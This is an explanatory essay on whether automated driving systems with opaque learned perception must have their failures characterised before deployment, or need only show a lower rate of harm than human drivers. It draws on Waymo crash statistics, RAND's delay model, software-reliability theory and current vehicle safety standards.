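# Comparing failure rates of learned perception systems with human error: what a safer-on-average system must show about its failures

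## Perception failures, crashes and the human baseline

An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set limits, with no human driver responsible for watching the road. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, runs one such system and publishes its mileage, so its crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Most people think they know why humans crash, citing causes such as drinking, speeding or using a phone. The automated system relies on trained neural networks, and even its builders may be unable to explain some of its failures.

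Many steps separate sensor data from a crash, and crash counts don't include most of the errors that occur in those steps.

### From sensor data to a driving decision

The chain starts with sensing. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Detection locates objects in these data, usually by drawing a box around each one, and classification labels each object as a car, cyclist, pedestrian or other type. Tracking links the boxes across frames, so that the system can recognize a cyclist as the same one a tenth of a second later and estimate the cyclist's speed and heading. Prediction extends each track a few seconds into the future. Planning then chooses a path and a speed for the car.

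Learned perception covers the stages from detection to prediction, in which trained neural networks turn sensor data into objects, positions and predicted paths. Developers divide this work differently, and some train one network to do several of these jobs at once, but the stages are still useful for describing where an error occurred.

When a car approaches a cyclist at a junction in the rain, water on a camera lens may blur the image. The blur is harmless if the lidar still returns a clear shape and the lens clears a second later. But only the camera can read the colour of the traffic light, and a car that mistakes red for green may hit the cyclist. The detector may also miss her in two frames and find her in the third. At ten frames a second, the car loses a fifth of a second, which is harmless when she is sixty metres away but may not be at six.

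Wrong labels are often harmless too. If a cyclist waiting at the kerb is labelled "pedestrian", the car still keeps clear of her because she takes up the same space. The label matters once she rides off, because the system predicts her path at walking pace until a few frames of tracking show her doing 15 miles per hour. If the tracker swaps her with another cyclist who is turning, the system wrongly predicts that she will turn. The next frames usually correct this, but too late if the car has already pulled out. Prediction can also fail when every earlier stage has worked, as when the system predicts that she will ride straight on but she swerves around an open car door. The swerve is harmless if the next lane is empty, and a car some way behind her can detect it in the following frames and brake, but a car alongside hits her.

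Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, built a probabilistic model of the same possibilities. In their model, the system detects a hazard in time, detects it late or misses it. Some missed hazards pass without a crash, as when the car in front speeds up again, and some hazards detected in time still end in one, as when another vehicle cuts in too close.

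### Why an error rate is not a crash rate

A developer's safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found a gap in such arguments between claims about the vehicle and claims about its components. One earlier template included a sample claim that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but nothing in the template connected the two. Salay and colleagues point out that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close but inconsequential when it is far away. In their left-turn example, the car turns into the path of oncoming traffic only after a run of errors over several frames.

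Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, tried to supply the connection. They separate errors that overstate the danger, such as a phantom obstacle, from errors that understate it, such as a missed car. An error of either kind produces a collision only if it falls in a traffic situation where it matters, so the crash rate is

$$\lambda = \lambda_{1}\,p_{1} + \lambda_{2}\,p_{2}$$

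Here $\lambda_1$ is the hourly rate of errors that overstate danger (false alarms), and $p_1$ is the probability of being in a situation where such an error would cause a collision, such as when another car is close behind. The same quantities for errors that understate danger (misses) are $\lambda_2$ and $p_2$. Oboril and colleagues calculated from drone recordings of German motorways that $p_2$ is about 0.2, so roughly a fifth of severe misses, those capable of causing serious injury, would end in a crash. False alarms mattered much less on those roads. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm could cause a serious collision only if the vehicle behind was less than 20 metres away.

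Oboril and colleagues then used their model to estimate a crash rate for PointPillars, a research-grade lidar detector that finds about 90% of objects. In 1.4 hours of recordings, or 25,200 frames, the detector produced three severe misses covering 17 frames, about one frame in 1,500. From this, they estimated a serious crash every 0.4 hours, compared with one in about 130,000 hours for a human on a German motorway. The estimate is not a forecast for a real robotaxi, because it assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary and that the car was travelling at the maximum speed for the road. They expected a commercial system with several kinds of sensor to do far better.

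The multiplication also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that perception errors and dangerous situations occur independently. A truck lying on its side across a lane is both hard to recognise and dangerous to miss. When the same scene makes an error both more likely and more dangerous, the product of the two averages will be too low. The same perception error rate can also lead to different crash rates depending on where and how fast the car is driving. In the model of Popov and colleagues, a given probability of overlooking a hazard increases serious accidents more between intersections than at them in fast driving, and the reverse is true in slow driving.

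Perception errors also can't be inferred from the crash rate, because planning can fail even when perception is perfect, and other people drive into robotaxis. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes behind the figure of 1.28, Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo vehicle the primary contributor in five and possibly in another five, or between 0.1 and 0.2 crashes per million miles. This rate isn't comparable with the human rate of 4.06, which covers every crash a driver was in, whoever caused it. But only a small share of Waymo's already few crashes involve failures that need explaining, which is good for passengers but makes those failures hard to study.

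### Why learned components resist explanation

After a crash, engineers can replay the recording and usually find the stage where the error began. They may see, for example, that the detector drew no box around a cyclist. They have more difficulty explaining why it missed that cyclist when it had detected many others.

In older safety engineering, machines followed written rules that an inspector could check. For example, a factory robot stops when its laser measures an obstacle nearer than its braking distance. No one has managed to write a corresponding rule for what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so developers use machine learning. They show a network many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. Because the network's behaviour comes from these examples, an inspector may read every number and still not know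 what it will do with a pedestrian in a carnival costume.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists four obstacles to assurance. There is no written specification, and the models are opaque. Images vary in too many ways for anyone to validate a network on everything it might encounter. A network can also be wrong with high confidence, so its confidence score does not reliably signal errors. The paper also warns that networks make mistakes on familiar inputs too, and that some unfamiliar inputs do no harm.

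Engineers can still study failures by varying the image, looking for gaps in the training data and comparing one failure with another. How much they learn varies greatly between failures.

### Four things to know about a failure

Investigators can know how often a failure occurs, in what conditions, by what mechanism, and whether a fix holds. A hypothetical crash shows how useful each of these facts is. A delivery truck has stopped in the street with its tail-lift, a thin steel plate, sticking out behind it at bumper height. A driverless car pulls up behind the truck and hits the plate.

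Suppose the fleet has hit delivery trucks' tail-lifts ten times in 20 million miles. That rate of one strike per two million miles is enough for a comparison with human drivers, who presumably hit tail-lifts too. But it doesn't help predict what will happen in a city with twice as many delivery trucks.

That requires knowing the conditions in which the strikes happened. Engineers compare the ten recordings and find that every strike happened below 10 miles per hour with the lift lowered, while the weather and time of day varied. The lowered lift is a triggering condition, a feature of the road scene that sets off a failure in a system working as designed. Other examples are low sun and a vehicle towed backwards. The operator can now estimate the risk on each street and keep its cars away from loading bays in the morning. It can also consider how severe a strike could be, because someone will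 eventually be standing on the lift plate when a car hits it.

The ten strikes make up a failure class, which is a group of failures that share a condition or mechanism and that one fix could remove. Suppose the fleet has an eleventh crash, in which a car brakes hard on an empty road, the van behind runs into it, and nothing in the recording explains the braking. That crash belongs to the unexplained remainder, the share of failures, seen or still to come, that fall into no known failure class.

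The cause of these failures is not yet known. Perhaps the people who labelled the training images drew their boxes around the body of the truck and left out the lift, so the network learned that trucks end at their doors. Or perhaps the network marks the lift correctly and a later filter discards the few laser returns from its thin edge. Both explanations fit all ten recordings, but they imply different future collisions. If the labels are the cause, the car will hit the ramps of car transporters and other things that stick out of vehicles; if the filter is the cause, it will hit barrier arms and overhanging planks. Engineers who know the mechanism can predict failures that have not happened yet, which they cannot do from a failure count alone.

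The operator then corrects the labels, retrains the network and replays the ten recordings without a strike. This is weak evidence, since the engineers built the fix from those same recordings. New road miles provide better evidence but take longer to collect. At the old rate, the fleet would average two strikes per four million miles, so even if the fix did nothing, there would be about a one in seven chance of no strikes over that distance ($e^{-2} \approx 0.135$). Over twelve million miles, that chance falls to about one in 400. Retraining can also change the network's outputs for other objects on the road, so someone has to check that improving tail-lift detection has not made wheelchairs harder to detect.

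Failure characterisation covers everything known here beyond the number ten, namely the conditions, mechanism and severity of the failures and whether the fix holds. It matters more for a fleet than for a person because every vehicle running the same software has the tail-lift problem, so many can fail in the same way at once.

### Which system, and which human

Everything so far concerns cars that drive themselves. The standard scale of driving automation, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a human supervises. That human must be ready to take control at any time, with or without a warning, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*.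 The international motoring federation, FIA, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention to the road.

Crash statistics need to separate supervised from driverless driving. A supervised car's record reflects both the system and the human, who catches some perception failures before they become crashes but also makes mistakes, so it doesn't show how the system would have done alone. The same is true of a Level 4 car, which needs no human within its set conditions, when it has a test driver on board. Teoh and colleagues found 89 Waymo crashes that were or may have been reportable, and used only the 64 from driverless operation to calculate the rate of 1.28. Waymo calls miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle or controlling it remotely "rider-only" miles. The term is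 slightly misleading, since 31 of the 64 cars had nobody in them.

The human crash rate must also cover comparable driving. An automated system drives only within its operating domain, the places, road types, speeds and weather in which it has permission to drive. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human figures. The result is a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers adjusted to the same places, roads and kinds of crash as the system's record.

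That benchmark is an average that includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that it measures how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive. Popov and colleagues think manufacturers will realistically have to beat good drivers. Regulators also lean toward using a good driver as the standard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. The January draft used the fuller phrase "competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

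Whether a system counts as safer than human drivers can depend on whether it is compared with the average driver or with careful, sober ones. Suppose, for illustration, that careful, sober drivers have two reportable crashes per million miles and the average is four. A system with three would reduce crashes if it replaced a cross-section of drivers, but increase them if it replaced only the careful, sober ones.

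A system has a positive risk balance if it causes less total harm than human drivers would over the same driving. In 2017, a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving set a similar condition, calling licensing unjustifiable without the promise of "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted in Oboril et al.). A system that crashes less often than human drivers could still lack a positive risk balance if its crashes were severe enough. A system with a positive risk balance can also injure some people whom a human driver would not have hit.

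## The view that a lower rate of harm is enough

On one view, an automated driving system should be deployed if it has a positive risk balance, meaning that it causes less harm than human drivers, even if nobody can explain its remaining failures. People who hold this view usually welcome explanations, which help engineers reduce harm further, but they don't require them before deployment.

Supporters of this view argue that an injury is just as bad whether or not people understand the error that caused it. A pedestrian with a broken leg gains nothing from learning that the driver was looking at his phone. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people in a city next year and an automated fleet would injure 40. If the city keeps the human drivers because their errors are easier to explain, 60 more people get hurt. The 40 may include a few people whom a human driver would not have injured,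 and those cases will get most of the attention because nobody can identify the people the fleet would have spared.

Waiting for explanations therefore does harm too. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or about 108 a day. They offer airbags as a precedent. Early airbags could kill people sitting in the wrong position, and one estimate attributes 320 deaths to airbags up to the start of 2009. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Few people would now wish that carmakers had held airbags back until they harmed nobody. Engineers had to learn how airbags killed people before they could redesign them, but airbags were already saving lives while they learned.

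### The RAND study of delay

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published an early version of the argument in 2015. *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* proposed allowing driverless cars once they were safer than the average human driver. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many lives would be saved by allowing automated cars on sale when they were 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

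Their model needs assumptions about how much Americans will drive, how quickly human-driven cars will become safer, when and how widely automated cars will spread, and how safe those cars will be at launch and later. It also needs to know whether automated cars will make people travel more and whether cars already sold can receive improvements. From these, it estimates road deaths in each year with and without automated cars. If total mileage stays the same, the core of the calculation is roughly

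$$\text{lives saved in year } t = D_t \, s_t \, g_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the number of deaths that would occur if people did all the driving, $s_t$ is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and $g_t$ is how much safer they are, as a fraction. If $D_t$ is 40,000 a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles save 200 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 28,800.

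Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 combinations of assumptions. The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all of them in the short term and in every one in the long term, often by more than half a million. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of all miles after forty years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, reach the same share in thirty years, and save 580,000 lives.

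Little of this difference comes from the early cars being slightly better than people. A simplified version of the calculation uses 40,000 deaths a year and straight-line increases in safety and uptake. It gives about 840,000 lives saved for the early launch and 430,000 for the late one, nearly the same ratio as RAND's. Only 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved in the first fifteen years, while the cars are still improving. The early launch saves more lives mainly because its cars already drive 40% of all miles in 2040, when the late ones first go on sale.

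The result therefore depends on how early deployment affects later years. Kalra and Groves expected cars to improve mainly by driving on public roads. They accepted that waiting might cause no extra deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment, but thought this implausible. Their conclusion also depends on people continuing to buy the cars after the first fatal crashes. Kalra warned that a backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. In the simplified version, a backlash in 2025 would have to keep the cars off the road for about fifteen years before the early launch did worse than the late one. This assumes that uptake then resumed where it had stopped and that the cars came back 90% safer.

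The RAND report's recommendation was more cautious than its headline result. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the researchers wrote that a standard just above the average driver might be too permissive given what society expects of machines, and that "a middle ground" might save the most lives. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, an automated vehicle developer, though RAND states he had no influence on the report.

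Kalra had taken the same logic further in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). She suggested that cars not yet as safe as human drivers might save more lives overall if early deployment helped them improve fast enough. Unlike the case for a lower rate of harm at launch, this argument accepts extra injuries now in exchange for fewer later, and the people who get hurt may not be the ones who benefit. She also thought the "safer than average" standard could encourage companies to make cars only as safe as the rule required.

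### What has happened since 2017

Kalra and Groves explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) that the model does not predict how fast automated cars will spread or improve. Its dates were illustrations of what seemed possible at the time, and uptake has been far slower. In December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues found that cars able to drive without human backup were still mostly in commercial fleets such as robotaxis. Waymo now adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is about 0.006% of American driving. Even if its cars prevented nine in ten of the deaths expected in that share of driving, they would save only about two lives a year.

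Safety seems to have improved faster than uptake. According to Waymo figures reported by El Español, the company's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate is 82% lower, and the rate of crashes causing serious injury or death is 95% lower. If these figures hold up, one company has passed the 75% mark, at least for injuries, while driving a tiny share of the country's miles. Kalra and Groves had considered this kind of progress implausible, and it suggests that a strict entry standard might have led to fewer deaths than they estimated. The comparison is loose, because Waymo operates a managed fleet in chosen cities and RAND modelled cars that consumers would buy and use across the country.

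The argument against delay is stronger than it was in 2017, though, for a system that has already passed the mark, because the safety gain lost with each mile it doesn't drive is much larger than 10%.

Public trust has remained a constraint. *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles* cites annual surveys in which fewer than a third of Americans trusted automated vehicles to make a crash less likely. In a survey cited in *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, people expected driverless cars to be four to five times safer than human-driven ones. This expectation of 75% to 80% less harm is much closer to RAND's stricter policies than to its permissive one.

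### The argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended a similar view of medical AI in 2019. Critics had objected to neural networks that diagnose disease accurately but whose diagnoses can't be explained. London replied that doctors often use treatments they can't explain either. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Engineers know nearly everything that makes a bridge stand or fall, so it makes sense to demand a causal explanation from them. Doctors know much less about the body, so a careful trial is often more reliable than the theory behind the treatment.

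A convincing explanation can lead to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. The theory was plausible and easy to explain to patients, but clinical trials showed that it was false. London concluded that patients face avoidable risk when people prefer a less accurate system because they can understand it.

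London did not think general accuracy was enough. He wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which tests had shown it to be reliable, compare it with existing care in trials that measured patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards. One of his examples, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, shows why the limits matter. It ranked asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. London argued that the network was right about who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needed that care. This is a fair answer, but a hospital that saw only the network's accuracy score would not have known to avoid that mistake.

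The argument is weaker for driving than for medicine because nobody assigns car journeys at random. A randomised drug trial assigns patients to the drug or to a comparison group by chance, so the groups should differ only in their treatment. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of one automated system in San Francisco, where the areas chosen for early testing had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into busier areas, and the crash rate expected of humans doing the same driving rose to more than 30% above the county's. Researchers can adjust for differences like this if they have measured them, but random assignment also deals with unmeasured ones.

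A drug also stays the same after its trial, while developers keep changing driving software, so part of any long driving record comes from versions no longer on the road. And a doctor can usually overrule a strange diagnosis, whereas a driverless car acts autonomously. In a 2025 review of the debate over explainability in medicine, Blackman found a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all opaque medical AI.

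These differences don't undermine London's main point that, where theory is poor, a good measurement deserves more trust than a plausible explanation. But a crash comparison is a weaker measurement than a randomised trial, so it justifies less confidence.

### Who holds the view now

The view now has supporters among American road safety officials. In July 2026, the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the states' highway safety offices, responded to the study by Teoh and colleagues that found 68% fewer reportable crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. In the response, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), GHSA's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, argued that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard", as it had been for seat belts and airbags. He complained that people had expected automated vehicles to be flawless while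 accepting a human record of more than 36,000 deaths a year. He wanted them to judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles rather than by a viral video or an isolated incident.

Adkins also asked that officials have the tools to monitor performance and identify emerging safety issues. A crash rate alone would not be enough for this, because a new kind of failure may injure several people before the average changes noticeably.

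Both Adkins and RAND argue against people who demand perfection. Asking a company to explain its known failures is a much smaller demand. It might delay deployment by months rather than the twenty years in RAND's example, and correspondingly fewer people would die because of the delay. The argument against delay still applies, but its strength depends on how long the explanation would take, and nobody knows how long that is for some neural network failures.

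### Harm moved from one group to another

Total harm can fall while some people become less safe. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports this objection from the philosopher Patrick Lin, who argued that a reduction in deaths could be unethical if it made one group safer by putting another in more danger. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and automated cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 cyclists. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but cyclists' deaths would rise by half. The cyclists would face this added risk because of a technology that only the car passengers chose and benefit from.

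Someone who judges by outcomes can reply that researchers can measure outcomes for each group separately. Waymo's figures in El Español show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Lin's hypothetical does not describe Waymo on these numbers. Crash deaths are also unequal under human driving, and keeping human drivers would leave those differences in place. *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles* reports that American Indian and Alaska Native people die in crashes at twice the general rate, and that Black people are close to 20% more likely than average to die in one.

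The reply works only for groups that someone has thought to count. Crash reports usually distinguish cyclists from pedestrians, but a separate rate for wheelchair users would need a record of who used a wheelchair, an estimate of how often human drivers hit them, and enough miles to compare two low rates. Engineers can identify other groups only by studying the failures. In the earlier delivery-truck example, someone found that people standing on lowered tail-lifts were at risk only by comparing ten recordings and seeing what the strikes had in common. Measuring harm by group therefore requires characterising the failures to some extent, at least the conditions in which they occur.

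### Evidence that would count against a system

The clearest evidence against a system would be a rate of harm above the human benchmark, over enough miles to rule out bad luck. A clearly higher rate for one group of road users would also count against it, as would a rise in severe injuries hidden by a fall in minor ones. Deaths are too rare for a quick comparison. Kalra calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no worse than the human one. A new system has no record, so she accepted that regulators would have to estimate its safety in some other way before it was widely deployed.

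Comparing crash rates requires mileage as well as a count of crashes. The trucking magazine Land Line reports in *California to Waymo* (2026) that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026, up to 19 November. Without mileage, the count can't show whether Waymo's cars crash more often per mile than other companies' cars or simply drive more.

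The same article covers a harder case, in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. The department called Waymo's driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a recall filing that lists eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which, according to Waymo, caused a collision or injury. Someone who counts only harm that has already happened would not count these incidents against the system.

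A more reasonable version of the view also counts expected harm. Its supporters would multiply the rate of these incursions by the chance that one injures a worker, much as Oboril and colleagues multiplied perception errors by dangerous situations, and compare the result with human driving on the same freeways. But police records are unlikely to include most human drivers who stray into a closed lane and leave without hitting anything. The chance of injury also depends on what the car does next. A car that stops at the first cone is far less dangerous than one that continues at 60 miles per hour, and eleven incidents without an injury are too few for injury counts to show that difference.

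## The view that failures must be understood first

Many safety engineers believe a low crash rate is not enough to justify putting an automated driving system on the road. They also want to know when and why it fails, because a rate measured in one place may not hold in another. The eleven times Waymo's cars entered closed lanes would worry them even though nobody got hurt, since the cars will encounter closed lanes wherever they drive.

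The strict version of this view would keep a system off the road until engineers could explain every failure. Under a milder version, developers would have to search for causes, deal with the ones they find, and show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Current safety standards are closer to the milder version. The reasoning behind both comes from older arguments about aircraft software.

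### Random and systematic failures

Hardware often fails because it wears out or breaks, and engineers call these failures random. A manufacturer can measure the failure rate of a thousand identical pumps, and the next thousand will fail at much the same rate. Identical pumps also tend to fail at different times, so a spare can take over when the first one fails.

Software doesn't wear out. As Butler and Finelli of NASA explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), its faults are there from the start, and each input either triggers one or doesn't. Engineers call these failures systematic. They can still look random from outside, because nobody controls which inputs arrive. If each input has a probability $p$ of triggering a fault, and the program receives $K$ inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours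 is

$$P(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Kpt}$$

The value of $p$ depends on the environment as well as the program. A program that mishandles 29 February may work perfectly for nearly four years before every copy fails on the same day. A spare copy would not help, and no one could have foreseen this from the previous year's failure rate of zero.

Trained networks also fail systematically, but what triggers their failures is harder to state. A trained network normally repeats an error when given exactly the same image, but it may get a slightly different image right. A condition such as heavy rain therefore usually makes a failure more likely rather than certain.

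Some of these errors come from the method itself rather than from a mistake by the developer. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes three sources: the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training examples are only a sample of the world, and the training procedure may not find the best parameters. An engineer can reduce these errors but can't eliminate them by fixing a line of code.

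### How much testing can prove

Butler and Finelli considered aircraft systems with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a perfect test should give. For someone who starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, they calculated that

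$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is one in eleven. Someone who already had good reasons to trust the software can claim a higher chance, but most of the increase comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.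 A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

Driving requires much less reliability than these aircraft systems do. Kalra's figure of 275 million miles without a fatality corresponds to a human rate of about one death per 92 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per three million hours, within the range Butler and Finelli called "moderate". Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would be about nine million hours at that speed, which is enough to learn a good deal about injuries but only a little about deaths. The case against relying on tests is therefore strongest before launch, when a system has no such record, and after a major software change, when the old record may no longer apply.

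Littlewood and Strigini also accepted that a machine needn't be extremely reliable if it replaces people who often fail. Their example was robotic surgery, where they thought a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. The same reasoning supports deploying a driving system that is merely better than human drivers.

### What they wanted besides tests

Butler and Finelli called for "credible" methods of producing reliable software but did not specify any. Johnson and Butler, both at NASA, were more specific in *Design for Validation*. They wanted engineers to specify and verify these systems mathematically, and to design them so that such verification is practical. They also wanted the systems to have few enough interacting components for engineers to analyze their reliability accurately. Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs that differ little from trusted earlier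 ones, with the safety-critical functions in separate subsystems. They also suggested demanding less of software. British nuclear guidance, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from other safety mechanisms.

Much of this advice is hard to apply to learned perception. A proof requires a specification, and nobody has written one for what a pedestrian looks like. Retraining can change a network's response to every object, so it is hard to treat a new version as a small change from the old one.

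Separation is more promising. For example, a short hand-written program could brake whenever the lidar detects something solid in the car's path, whatever the network has labelled it. The program would help most if it worked well where the network fails, but this is difficult to achieve. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. Heavy rain may similarly be hard for both the network and the braking program, since it can degrade both camera images and lidar returns.

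Both 1993 papers argue that tests can't justify the most extreme claims about reliability, but neither asks engineers to explain every failure before deployment. Littlewood and Strigini want other evidence to count only for what it can support. Aviation certifiers had given up trying to measure the probability of software errors and relied on good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini thought was insufficient. They calculate that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, someone with no other information should still expect about a one in twelve chance that the next project will fall short. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that there was still little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked.

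### What engineers can do with a known pattern

Suppose a driving system fails on average once per million miles, and 90% of its failures happen in heavy rain, which makes up 5% of its miles. Each million miles then has an average of 0.9 failures over 50,000 miles of heavy rain and 0.1 over the other 950,000 miles. The failure rate is 18 per million miles in heavy rain and about 0.105 per million in other conditions. The operator can cut the overall rate by almost 90%, without changing the software, by keeping the cars parked in heavy rain.

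In general, if a condition accounts for a share $f$ of failures and a share $m$ of miles, avoiding it changes the failure rate from $r$ to

$$r' = r\,\frac{1-f}{1-m}$$

If the failures have no known pattern, the operator can still give up 5% of the miles, but on average those miles will contain only 5% of the failures. Then $f$ equals $m$, and the rate stays at one per million.

Knowing the pattern of failures also helps predict the failure rate elsewhere. In a city where heavy rain makes up 15% of the miles, the same unrestricted software would fail about 2.8 times per million miles, but an operator who knew only the average would expect one failure per million miles.

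The restriction may be less useful than it looks. Passengers who can't get a driverless car may drive themselves through the rain, so the effect on total harm depends on how often people crash in those conditions. If rain starts during a journey, the car also has to recognise it and stop somewhere safe. The 90% figure may also be wrong. If nine of the first ten failures happened in heavy rain, the link to rain is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 55%. The restriction would then leave a rate of about 0.47 rather than 0.105.

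To apply this restriction, the operator needs to know only the condition in which the failures occur. Knowing the mechanism would help predict related failures, as with the tail-lifts. If the problem is water on the camera lens, for example, spray from a lorry could cause the same failure after the rain has stopped.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, developed a way to find the conditions in which a perception network is unreliable while treating the network as a black box. They record whether it makes an error on each image, along with conditions such as the weather, type of road, time of day and image contrast. An algorithm groups similar conditions and learns readable rules about where errors occur. In one example, the rule for a city street in clear daytime weather predicts no error. Engineers calculate the error rate in each group,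 allow for the number of images in the group, and permit driving only where the resulting risk of a hazard is acceptable. The car also uses the rules while driving to detect unreliable conditions that these restrictions missed.

Salvi and colleagues say that effective safeguards require knowledge of what causes perception errors, but they look for those causes in external conditions. Their method doesn't explain what the network has learned, and it can find patterns only in conditions that somebody has recorded. If nobody notes whether the road is wet, it can't identify spray as a problem.

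California's freeway ban on Waymo is a cruder restriction of this kind because it covers all driverless freeway travel, although the incidents happened in construction zones. A ban limited to construction zones would have required the cars to identify every one, which they had just failed to do.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from systems that are working as designed, while the older ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions. Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, developers must identify the triggering condition and the weakness it exposes, then reduce the risk and test the result. Because they can't do this for undiscovered scenarios, they must search for those through broad testing and show that the risk from any they haven't found is acceptably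 low.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready. It covers safety requirements for the component, the quality of its training data, how its outputs could become unsafe, and checks once it is in use. For example, a developer might trace missed pedestrians to a shortage of night-time images without explaining how the network represents a pedestrian.

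UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, centres on the safety case. It lists hazards and other topics for the developer to address, and calls for independent assessment and for the developer to keep checking the safety case's claims against experience on the road. It sets no maximum crash rate and no minimum test mileage.

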